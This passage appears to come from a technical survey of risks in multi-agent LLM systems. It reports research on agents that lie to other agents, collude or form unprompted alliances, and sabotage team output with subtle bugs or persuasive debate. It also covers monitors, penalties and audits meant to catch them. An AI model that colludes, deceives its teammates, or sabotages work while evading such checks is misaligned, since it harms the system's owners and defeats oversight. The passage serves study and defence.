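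In a meeting-scheduling task, several agents falsely claimed that one participant was away all week, and belief in the claim grew roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it. When each liar instead lied about a different participant, fewer agents believed the claims, but the overall schedule suffered more. Belief stayed particularly low in networks where every agent could reach every other in one or two steps, because the agents could compare accounts.

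### Alliances that may help or harm

Agents with separate goals can also form alliances without being told to. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three agents, A, B and C, competed for one graphics processor. Each agent had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. An agent that finished a stage could send one other agent to the front of the queue, but then had to go to the back itself.

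In four of six trials, A used this option for C after completing its own first stage. A never used it for B, which was already next. In several logs, A described helping C as "Creating an ally", and C helped A in return in four trials. When the option was free, A and C tended to take all 20 cheap hours, leaving B unable to finish. With a fee of $80 per use, the alliance was only temporary and B was shut out less often.

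Huang and colleagues treat this as harmful monopolisation, but at their own prices, no agent would have finished its job if the agents had simply taken turns. Their three first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, leaving too few for a second stage, which would then have cost $600 when each agent had only $500. The free alliance completed two jobs, and the short-lived one completed one. Whether A and C colluded therefore depends on whether the system's owner wanted fair access or finished jobs. An auditor has to settle that before measuring any loss.

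In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents selling identical goods set prices over ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed high. They found collusion in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the agents were also advised to value long-term returns, and three of five when the agents were given a patient, long-term personality as well. Five runs per condition are too few to show which instructions encourage collusion. The researchers also report that warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough when agents could still benefit from exploiting the rules.

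### Written prohibitions and enforced penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether a written prohibition stops collusion. They simulated a market with two firms and two products, with a language model running each firm. In each round, the firms decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. Earlier work had found that such agents divide the market, each concentrating on a different product, even though they can't communicate directly.

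The study had three conditions. In the first, the firms only maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division. In the third, a program with fixed rules monitored production and market shares. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit with a minimum of $200, then suspensions. Firms could earn credits towards a lower penalty by returning to competitive behaviour. Each condition had 90 runs, spread across three models each paired with itself and three mixed pairs.

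| Condition | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The difference between no rules and the written prohibition could easily be due to chance. Under the written prohibition, average collusion on the study's scale from 0 to 4 fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Enforced penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so choosing models from different companies seems to offer little protection against collusion, though it may help against correlated errors.

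The theory behind the penalties is simple. For an agent that only maximises profit, collusion stops paying once

probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from collusion

If colluding brings in an extra $100 and the monitor catches it one time in four, the penalty must be at least $400 for the expected penalty to match the gain. A written prohibition without a penalty leaves the gain at $100 and the expected penalty at zero, so it can work only if the model gives weight to the rule itself.

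The fall from 50.0% to 5.6% needs some qualification, because the monitor reacted to high market concentration and to firms specialising in one product, and the researchers also calculated the severity of collusion from concentration and specialisation. The experiment therefore shows that the firms moved away from the pattern that brought fines. It is weaker evidence that customers were better off, since two firms could share each market equally and still keep prices high by producing less. Total profits fell by 16%, but fines account for some of that. The penalties were also more than a threat, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or sanction and the program imposed 427 fines in all.

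These agents were competitors told to maximise their own profit, so a prohibition on collusion conflicted with their main goal. It might work better in a team whose members share an assigned goal. Still, the result is a good reason not to make the instruction "do not collude" the only safeguard, particularly when the planner rewards workers individually.

### Auditing messages and checking claims

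Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies in cooperative teams, and both worked. In the ticket setting, they told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to collude, while another copy of the model read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public one. This audit cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the audit helped, but by an uncertain amount.

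An audit like this requires access to every channel the agents use. It also has trouble telling collusion from cooperation. The monitor had to flag any private agreement about which tasks agents would take or leave for each other, whatever the effect on the rest of the team, so the helpful message about avoiding duplicates would probably count as a violation. If workers need to divide jobs among themselves, having them do it in public could avoid many false alarms.

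The other remedy was to let agents check claims against a reliable record. In the meeting-scheduling task, the researchers gave every agent an unchangeable record of when the targeted participant was available. Acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none, although the colluding agents sent about as many messages as before. Unlike auditing, this doesn't require anyone to identify the coalition or judge its motives. The invoicing team's reviewer could do the same by running the strict test itself when two workers report it as broken.

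A record helps only if it is correct and covers the claim being made. It would not have stopped the provisioner from favouring its allies, because that coalition could succeed through its own decisions without deceiving anyone. For members like the provisioner, Nakamura and colleagues recommend stricter access controls or independent checks, but they did not test either.

### Sanctions, leniency and redesigned incentives

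*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers which of the methods governments have long used against colluding companies might work on AI agents. The simplest is a sanction, such as lowering a colluding agent's reward, taking away its tools or communication channels, or excluding it for a time. The paper cites a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which simple learning programs set prices on competing platforms. As the penalty for charging more than the market average increased, collusion fell almost to zero.

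A worker in a coding team is harder to punish. A fine matters to an agent instructed to maximise its profit, but a worker that stops after one task may have no running score to lose. Idowu and colleagues also note that developers can copy or slightly modify an agent to escape its record. Even without bad intent, if the planner replaces the refund worker with a new copy of the same model with the same instructions, the new worker may make the same agreement. Removing the permission to disable tests is a more dependable sanction because it works on every copy.

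Deciding whom to punish can also be difficult, because two agents may settle into a harmful pattern without an explicit agreement. A system that punishes every suspicious pattern could discourage useful cooperation. Severe sanctions are therefore poorly suited to weak evidence, such as a small positive coalition advantage.

Leniency programmes try to obtain evidence of collusion by rewarding a cartel member that reports the others. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents, under which the first to report a coalition and supply its logs would escape punishment and later reports would earn less leniency. Each member would then risk another reporting first.

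That pressure depends on members having something to lose and expecting others to defect. Two copies of one model may predict each other well, which could make each more confident that the other will stay silent, or that it will report. Rewards for reporting could also encourage false accusations, so a report should count only if the logs support it.

Changing the incentives can make collusion unattractive. Idowu and colleagues give the example of sealed-bid auctions, in which a cartel member can secretly undercut the agreed price and win. In open auctions, the other members would notice and could retaliate at once. *Breaking the Secret* applies a related idea to agents that act in the physical world, changing their payoffs so that coalition members do better by defecting.

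As in the auction example, a public record can help a coalition. A record of claimed and finished tasks prevents agents from duplicating work, but it also lets coalition members check that their partners are keeping a bargain. Hiding workers' choices would weaken the coalition but bring back the duplicated work. For a team with one owner, the record is probably worth keeping, because the owner can use it too.

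An easier option for the invoicing team is for its planner to stop ranking workers by merged changes and give credit only when the whole program passes tests that the workers can't edit. Workers would then gain nothing by agreeing to disable a test. But this would remove only the motive that the planner created. A worker following a hidden instruction to favour its partner, like the prompted pairs in COLOSSEUM, would still have a reason to collude.

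## Sabotage and faulty members

One member can spoil a team's work alone. If the refund worker's code pays out too much, the shop loses the same amount whether the worker did it by mistake or on purpose. The cause still matters when choosing a safeguard, because a member that makes honest mistakes doesn't try to hide them.

### Members that stop, err or work against the team

In the simplest fault, an agent stops working. If the refund worker crashes halfway through its task, the planner never receives a hand-off. A time limit, such as a lease, is enough for the planner to detect this and start a replacement.

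An erring member keeps delivering work, but some of it is wrong. A time limit won't catch these errors, but a good test often will. A saboteur is harder to catch because it can put its errors in whatever the tests don't cover.

The worst case is a Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way. It can do good work for weeks and then fall silent at a critical moment, or give a worker and a reviewer conflicting information. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Engineers design for this case because a defence against arbitrary behaviour also covers crashes and honest mistakes.

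An agent can become a saboteur after it joins a team. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious document found during a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in unrelated work.

A problem with the messages between members can look like a problem with a member. To the rest of the team, the sender of a lost message seems to have stopped working, and the sender of a message with a part missing seems to have made a mistake. A team is more likely to notice a missing message than an incomplete one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents in 15,882 runs. Among the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but the share was 76.2% when only part of a message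 was missing.

*ResMAS* (2026) found that teams with more agents and communication links withstood random agent failures better. Adding agents and links works less well against a member that tries to mislead the others.

### Damage through a member's own work

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty member into six existing multi-agent systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Without telling the other agents, they either rewrote the member's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or inserted errors directly into its messages. Two of the systems were linear, with each agent passing its work to the next; two were flat, with agents discussing the work as equals; and two were hierarchical, with an agent such as a judge above the others.

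Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, one figure for each kind of fault, and these don't fit an average of 5.5%. With only two systems per structure, differences in their instructions or in the number of agents could also explain part of the gap.

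Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to the top agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject the bad one. If they are right, a linear team should do much better once an agent at the end can correct the work. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, tested this on 164 short programming problems, using a chain of agents in which the engineer had instructions to insert subtle bugs. In the basic version, a tester reported on the code, but no agent acted on the report. In the other version, a "fixer" read the report and could change the code.

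| Model | Honest engineer, no fixer | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 84.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.2% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

The larger Qwen models were much better at sabotage because they were better at following instructions in general. They were also better at repairs. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the fixer was no more capable than the engineer it was correcting.

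This is a strong result, but the task was easy for the fixer. The largest Qwen model solves almost all these problems anyway, so the fixer could have rewritten the whole answer without finding the bug. In the invoicing program, a repair might require understanding thousands of lines of other agents' code. McAllister and colleagues also tested only one saboteur, which didn't adapt to the fixer, and no model larger than 27 billion parameters.

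Zhou and colleagues found a different ranking of team structures when they studied message faults. With these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of the advantage came from faults in the handoff of evidence from one agent to the agent that verifies it or makes the decision. When that message never arrived, the success rate of flat teams was about 66 percentage points higher. For faults at earlier stages, the difference was less than 0.7 points.

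The two rankings are compatible if the shape of the team matters less than whether the deciding agent has a second way to get the information and whether someone downstream of the bad member can change the result. A judge that compares several answers meets both conditions, while a manager that relies on one worker's report meets neither, however high it is in the hierarchy. In the invoicing team, the reviewer is a much more useful safeguard if it runs the refund tests itself than if it reads the refund worker's summary of them.

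How much harm a faulty member does also depends on the task. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a faulty member lowered performance by 22.6% on programming, 9.9% on arithmetic, 5.4% on judging texts and 4.7% on translation. A single wrong comparison can make a program fail, while a translation with one clumsy sentence is still mostly right.

Obvious errors did less harm than subtle ones. Agents caught syntax errors more easily than valid code that did the wrong thing. When a comment and the code disagreed, they tended to believe the comment. Some teams did better with inserted errors, by up to 12.1% in one system. An obvious mistake could prompt the other agents to ask for a correction, and the corrected version sometimes fixed older mistakes too.

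A faulty member did somewhat more damage when it gave instructions to others. In one of the linear systems, the team solved 22.0% of the programming problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. That difference of about eight problems is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the COLOSSEUM result that coalitions trying to cause damage did the most harm when they included the provisioner.

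Huang and colleagues tried two remedies in the weaker structures. They told every agent to challenge work that seemed wrong, and they added an inspector that checked and corrected messages. In one linear system, a faulty member had cut the programming score from 76.2% to 43.3%. With both remedies, the score rose to 75.0%.

### Persuading the other members

A saboteur can also harm the result by changing what honest members believe. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report that one persuasive adversary in a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably prevent this.

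Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues had found nearly the same range two years earlier in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024). In their main experiment, three agents debated multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The agents answered alone in the first round, and a majority vote after the third decided the result. One agent was an adversary instructed to defend a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by between 10% and almost 40%.

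An adversary can cause part of such a loss without persuading anyone, because it also takes up a vote. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three honest agents is then right about 90% of the time. If one of the three is replaced by an adversary that always votes for the same wrong answer, both of the others have to be right, which happens only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), a loss of 26 points. Real agents that share a model make many of the same mistakes, so the actual loss would be smaller.

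The change between the first round and the last is a better measure of persuasion, since the adversary votes wrongly in both. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points over the debate, depending on the questions, and agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points, so the other agents did change their answers. With GPT-4o, agreement with the adversary fell on all four sets of questions, while accuracy rose on two and dropped by about six points on the other two. Most of the harm to the GPT-4o teams probably came from the adversary's own vote.

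That resistance weakened when Amayuelas and colleagues made the adversary's arguments more convincing. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions about misconceptions fell by 5 points over the debate, where it had previously risen by 2.6. Longer debates didn't help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger teams, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but lost about the same proportion of their accuracy during the debate. Warning the agents about a possible adversary helped most models but not all.

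Osimi and Khoriaty found far less damage in a project built on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running teams of agents. Their GPT-4o mini agents answered school science questions in two rounds of discussion. Two honest agents reached 92% accuracy, and one agent alone reached 90%. When saboteurs joined but honest agents outnumbered them by one, accuracy fell by at most six points and hardly changed as both groups grew.

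The easier questions in the AutoGen project are a better explanation for the contrast, since an agent may be harder to persuade when it knows the answer than when it is guessing. An honest majority can't explain the contrast, because two of the three agents in the main experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues were honest too. If two honest agents are each right 90% of the time, both will be right between 81% of the time (if their mistakes are independent) and 90% (if they always make the same ones). The lowest accuracy in the AutoGen project was about 86%, roughly what one would expect if a single saboteur cast its vote and persuaded nobody.

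The models and the saboteurs also differed. GPT-4o mini is newer than GPT-3.5, the model that gave way most, and Osimi and Khoriaty describe their saboteurs as basic. No experiment has varied the questions, the model and the saboteur's skill together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, where a team leader discussed a problem with a misleading adviser, the outcome depended on the leader's instructions, the task, the number and order of agents, and even their names.

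Osimi and Khoriaty also tried teams of three saboteurs. Teams with no way of working together got 20.27% of the questions right, compared with under 8% for one that cooperated smoothly. Saboteurs can get in each other's way, so several uncoordinated ones may be less dangerous than their number suggests.

A member that is confident, stubborn and often wrong can affect a team much as a saboteur would, even if it misleads the others unintentionally. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated diagnoses based on photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet a Qwen model cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as the cause of a change of verdict.

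*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models which reason at length before answering held on to their initial beliefs more firmly, so newer models may be harder to persuade. But they also became much more persuasive when others could read their reasoning, so a team of such models could face a more convincing saboteur. A saboteur can also claim any confidence it likes, so instead of relying on members to report their own confidence, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) has the agents that receive an answer estimate how much confidence it deserves.

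### Delaying or blocking a decision

A saboteur that convinces nobody can still harm a team that has to agree before it can continue. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer studied this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) with a simple game. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one number. No agent has a stake in which number is chosen. In every round, each agent proposes a number to all the others with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

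The group succeeds if, when the game stops, all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. It can fail by never finishing, or by stopping without a valid agreement. In the invoicing team, the first failure would leave the workers without an agreed rule for rounding tax. The second would leave them with different rules, or with a rule that no honest worker had proposed. The first is usually easier to handle because the planner can see that no decision has arrived.

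Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games without Byzantine agents, using groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents that ran on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. A simple program could solve this version after one exchange of messages, for instance by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

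Warning agents that some of them might be Byzantine made agreement harder, even when none were. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents succeeded 59.1% of the time with the warning. When told instead that everyone was honest, they succeeded 75.4% of the time and took half as long.

The researchers then added between one and four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games for each combination. Even one Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. The games almost always failed by running out of time, and the agents still rarely agreed on an invalid number.

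The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement and won if time ran out, so this result doesn't show that saboteurs generally prefer delay, or that groups are good at resisting bad values. The stopping rule also helped them, because with eight honest agents and four Byzantine ones, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop if the others refused. The honest agents also had conflicting instructions, with one line requiring all agents to propose the same number and another requiring this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line could keep waiting for a saboteur to agree, although its voting instructions said that Byzantine agents might never do so.

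The test was lenient in other ways. A Byzantine agent had to send everyone the same message, and it couldn't block other agents' messages or impersonate another agent. Berdoz and colleagues also tried only one strategy for the saboteurs, so more capable or less restricted saboteurs might do more damage.

The success rates are probably a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform. Without Byzantine agents, a modest increase in model size raised the success rate from 15.8% for Qwen3-8B to 67.4% for Qwen3-14B. GPT-6 Astra coordinated reliably in the shared-memory experiment, but that was a different task and had no saboteur. It is less clear that larger models would cope better with Byzantine members, because the saboteurs would improve too, as they did in the programming teams without a fixer.

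The need for a sound procedure is more likely to carry over. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups of language models can fail to agree even when the share of Byzantine members is low enough for a known algorithm to guarantee agreement. The agents fail in these cases because they improvise. A team can avoid this by having the agents supply proposals and an ordinary program carry out the steps that turn them into a decision.

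## Premature consensus in debates between agents

The agents in the number game often failed to agree at all. When a question has a right answer, groups of agents tend instead to agree too soon. Premature consensus is agreement reached before anyone has properly examined the evidence or the dissenting answers, and it can happen without a saboteur. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the agents agreed prematurely or checked each other's work first.

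### How a 2 to 1 split becomes unanimous

Suppose the invoicing team's three workers debate the tax question, where the right answer is to round the total, not each line. In round 0, each worker answers alone. The refund worker has read the owner's requirements and answers correctly, while the other two choose to round each line. In every later round, each worker receives its own previous answer and the other two workers' previous answers and reasons, and then all three answer again at the same time.

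| Round | What the refund worker reads | What each of the other two reads | Answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | 2 for each line, 1 for the total |
| 1 | Two messages for each line | One message for each line, one for the total | 3 for each line |
| 2 | Two messages for each line | Two messages for each line | 3 for each line |

The refund worker is under more pressure in round 1 because it has two opponents, while each of the others has one opponent and one ally. Suppose a worker switches 60% of the time when it has two opponents and 10% of the time when it has one. After one round, the group is unanimous for the wrong answer 49% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9) and for the right one 0.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1). These rates are invented, but any group in which two opponents are more persuasive than one will drift towards its first majority, right or wrong.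 By round 2, the argument for the total has also disappeared from the messages, because workers see only the previous round.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models, each in debates between three copies of itself. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgement and whether to refuse harmful requests. When a group started with a 2 to 1 split and was unanimous after three rounds, its final answer matched the initial majority 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

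That figure doesn't prove conformity, because the dissenting agent may have noticed its own mistake. Batra and colleagues therefore had the same agents reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Groups with a 2 to 1 split became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often when they debated as when the agents reflected alone. In a longer test, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by round twelve of debate, compared with about 36% when the agents reflected alone.

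Debate also made groups less likely to abandon a wrong majority answer. When the first majority was wrong, all three agents ended up giving that wrong answer in 76% of debates, with both the Qwen and the Llama model. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama, partly because some of these groups were unanimous from the start.

Batra and colleagues separated the peers' answers from their reasoning and found that the reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence on the Qwen model and 60% on the Gemma model, so the agents weren't simply counting votes. But agents often settled on a new answer before writing any reasoning of their own. The researchers interrupted agents that were about to change their answer, just after they had read their peers' messages, and made them answer immediately. In 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, the agent already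 gave its new answer, compared with 13% to 35% when it was reconsidering alone. A thoughtful explanation in an agent's transcript is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning it gives caused the change.

### What debate adds to a second look

Three votes are worth more than one only if the voters don't all make the same mistakes. Batra and colleagues measure this with a standard formula:

effective votes = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

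Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. Three agents count as three votes if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and as one vote if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of solitary reflection.

This loss of independence did not make the groups less accurate. With Qwen and Gemma, the majority answer was right about 1.2 percentage points more often after three rounds than at the start, while Llama's 0.5-point gain could be due to chance. However, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than after reflection. With Llama, they occurred on 19.2% of questions, compared with 11.8% after reflection. This matters little for a planner that always accepts the majority answer, but it could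 do a lot of harm if the planner skips further checks when the agents all agree.

Agents can also converge without any debate. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.4%. To find out why, Shu repeated that round but gave the judges less information. The results below are for the 280 pieces that could be compared across all conditions.

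| What the judges received before answering again | Unanimous verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdicts) | 43% |
| A request to look again, with nothing from other judges | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

About 80% of the rise in unanimity came from asking the judges to look again. This seems to conflict with the results of Batra and colleagues, whose agents mostly went on disagreeing when they reflected alone. The difference may be because Shu's judges had only two options and ran at a temperature of 0, which minimizes randomness in a model's choice of words, while Batra's agents ran at a temperature of 1 and often had more options. Shu also excluded more than half of the 600 pieces of code because a judge's reply was unreadable, and the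 excluded pieces were much more contentious than the rest. No experiment has varied these conditions separately.

Shu takes it as evidence that judges follow a displayed majority even when the verdicts shown are random, since 89.5% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority. But 82% of the random verdicts were "correct", so nearly every random majority was for "correct". The figure would be much the same if judges simply tended to switch to "correct" on a second look.

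### Why a check works better before the debate

Some teams add a mechanical check to a panel's vote. Shu ran each piece of code on a fifth of its tests and let the result replace one judge's vote. With seven votes, replacing one can change the decision only if the split is 4 to 3. Shu tried the replacement for each judge on each of the 291 pieces, 2,037 trials in all. Before the debate, the replacement changed the decision in 8 trials, always for the better. After one or more rounds of debate, it changed none.

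Before the debate, the check raised average accuracy by only 0.39 percentage points, and all eight corrections concerned the same two pieces of code. The zero results after the debate also depend on giving the check only one vote in seven. If the invoicing team's reviewer runs the refund test and the program refunds $100 for an $80 coat, that result should decide the outcome, even if all three workers have voted that the code is fine.

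Early disagreement can also help the planner find errors, though it was a weak signal in this panel. The panel was wrong about 24 of the 291 pieces at first, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those 24. After three rounds it was wrong about 22, all unanimously. Shu describes this as losing a signal that had flagged two-thirds of the errors. But the judges had initially split on about 60% of all pieces, and by Shu's counts the panel was wrong in about 9% of split decisions and 7% of unanimous ones.

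The panel was less reliable when its vote was close. On all 600 original pieces, it was right in 65.3% of the 4 to 3 splits and 85.5% of its other decisions. The close splits made up 16% of the decisions and about a third of the errors, so a planner that can make only a few careful checks should use them on these splits, before any panel member reconsiders.

### How groups lose a right answer

A debate can also end in a wrong answer when some agents have the right one. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested groups of ten identical agents on hard arithmetic and on difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics. The agents answered alone, revised twice after reading each other's answers, and then chose the most common answer. With Ministral-3-8B on arithmetic, at least one agent ended with the right answer in 53.0% of cases, but the group chose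 it in only 20.7% of cases. When the agents revised without seeing each other's answers, the group was right in 48.3% of cases.

After debating, an average of 42.3% of the agents supported the most common answer, compared with 55.2% when they revised alone, so a majority overruling a correct minority probably doesn't explain this result. Agents that had the right answer dropped it 70% of the time after reading the others' messages. The extra text seems to have confused this model. In 56% of the cases that only solitary revision got right, the debate had started with a majority for the right answer.

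The gap between how often at least one agent has the right answer and how often the group chooses it is also a poor measure of conformity because, with ten agents and four options, one will often be right by luck. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 13.7 percentage points after debate but 21.0 after the agents revised their answers alone, because debate left fewer different answers in the group.

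Qwen's results on those questions are a better example of premature consensus. After debate, 90.1% of the agents agreed and the group was right 60.7% of the time. After solitary revision, which used about a third of the tokens, 81.7% agreed and the group was right 66.7% of the time. But this advantage in accuracy disappeared at a higher temperature, where the group was right 61.7% of the time after debate and 60.0% after solitary revision, a difference that could be due to chance.

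None of these debate experiments used the strongest current models, but a larger model isn't necessarily more independent. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's preliminary arithmetic test, agreement after debate reached 96.5% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 83.5% for the smaller one. The larger model was right 58.6% of the time after debate and 63.0% after revising alone.

### Giving in while still representing the original premise

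An agent may adopt the majority's answer while still representing a fact that supports its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to identify Spain and then Madrid. The agent first answers alone, then answers again after three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Neither the agent nor its peers mention Spain at any point.

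Just as the agent begins its second answer, the researchers examine the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates the activity into words the model is disposed to produce. They measure how often the unspoken middle step, such as "Spain", is among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, and subtract the rate for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means that the original step appears no more often than the unrelated entity.

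Among agents that gave in to the majority, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B. It was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose to 0.25 when the researchers hid the agent's own first answer from it. In effect, some of these models still worked out "Spain" while writing "Rome". (In practice, most agents that gave in did so on questions about birthplaces and universities, not capitals.)

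This is good evidence that an agent can change its answer without changing its premise, but it doesn't show what the agent believes. A model may work out "Spain" simply because the question mentions the Sagrada Família. Strengthening the internal signal for the original step brought back the original answer at most 41% of the time in the smaller Qwen model and 19% in the larger one, and had no effect in Gemma or Llama. So there is evidence that the retained premise could still lead to the old answer only for the Qwen models, and it is weak for the larger one.

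A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered the agents to name a different middle step, the original step almost vanished from the readout in three of the four models, although nobody had persuaded them of anything. The scores also depend on the cut-off, falling to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others if a word has to be among the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100. The test works only on facts a model already knows, which were 3% to 9% of the collection.

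Reading agents' hidden answers from their internal states isn't yet a practical way to recover a minority view. When Ni and Zou let agents debate freely, first-round votes based on these readouts were no more accurate than votes based on what the agents wrote.

### How a small bias can tip a whole group

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains sudden agreement with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Suppose agents choose between options A and B. Let m be the group's average position, which is 1 if everyone chooses A, −1 if everyone chooses B and 0 if they are evenly split. In its simplest form, the model predicts the next round like this:

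m in the next round = tanh[(J × m + h) / T]

J is the strength of conformity, h is the agents' own bias towards A, and T is the randomness in their choices, which sampling temperature controls. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The tipping point is where J equals T. The table shows the share of agents choosing A when J is 1, h is 0.05 and the group starts evenly split.

| Round | More randomness (T = 2) | Less randomness (T = 0.5) |
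|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 2 | 52% | 65% |
| 3 | 52% | 80% |
| 4 | 52% | 93% |
| 5 | 52% | 97% |

When conformity is weaker than the randomness, chance variation in the agents' choices keeps the lead small. When conformity is stronger, a small lead causes more agents to join the leading answer, which widens the lead and causes still more to join. The switch between these two patterns is sudden only in an infinitely large group, and is more gradual in a debate between three to ten agents. The equation works for any kind of bias, so if h favours the right answer, the same process produces a correct consensus.

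In one of Okawa's experiments, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose investments. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American shares turned into a consensus within one or two rounds, and returns were worse. At higher temperatures, the groups resisted the bias better. Groups of six GPT-3.5 agents that compared pairs of answers behaved similarly and came to favour answers written by GPT-3.5.

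Other experiments suggest that raising the temperature does not reliably prevent premature consensus. Batra and colleagues ran debates at a temperature of 1, and these still ended almost unanimously. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it from 0.4 to 0.7, which made the first answers more varied but hardly changed the final agreement or the accuracy of debate. The temperature at which a group tips depends on how strongly its agents conform, which probably varies with the model, the prompt and the question, so a planner is unlikely to know it in advance.

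Okawa also finds that mixing different kinds of agents makes the shift more gradual, which fits the model, where agents with different biases or levels of conformity don't all tip at the same point. But a mixed team can still end up unanimous. Shu's seven judges came from seven providers, and they reached 95% unanimity after one round.

### Relationships and network shape

How a prompt describes the other agents can affect how readily a group agrees. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements to agents' prompts about how much the agents liked or trusted each other, or how open they were to each other's influence. Three different models then debated under the same rules in every condition.

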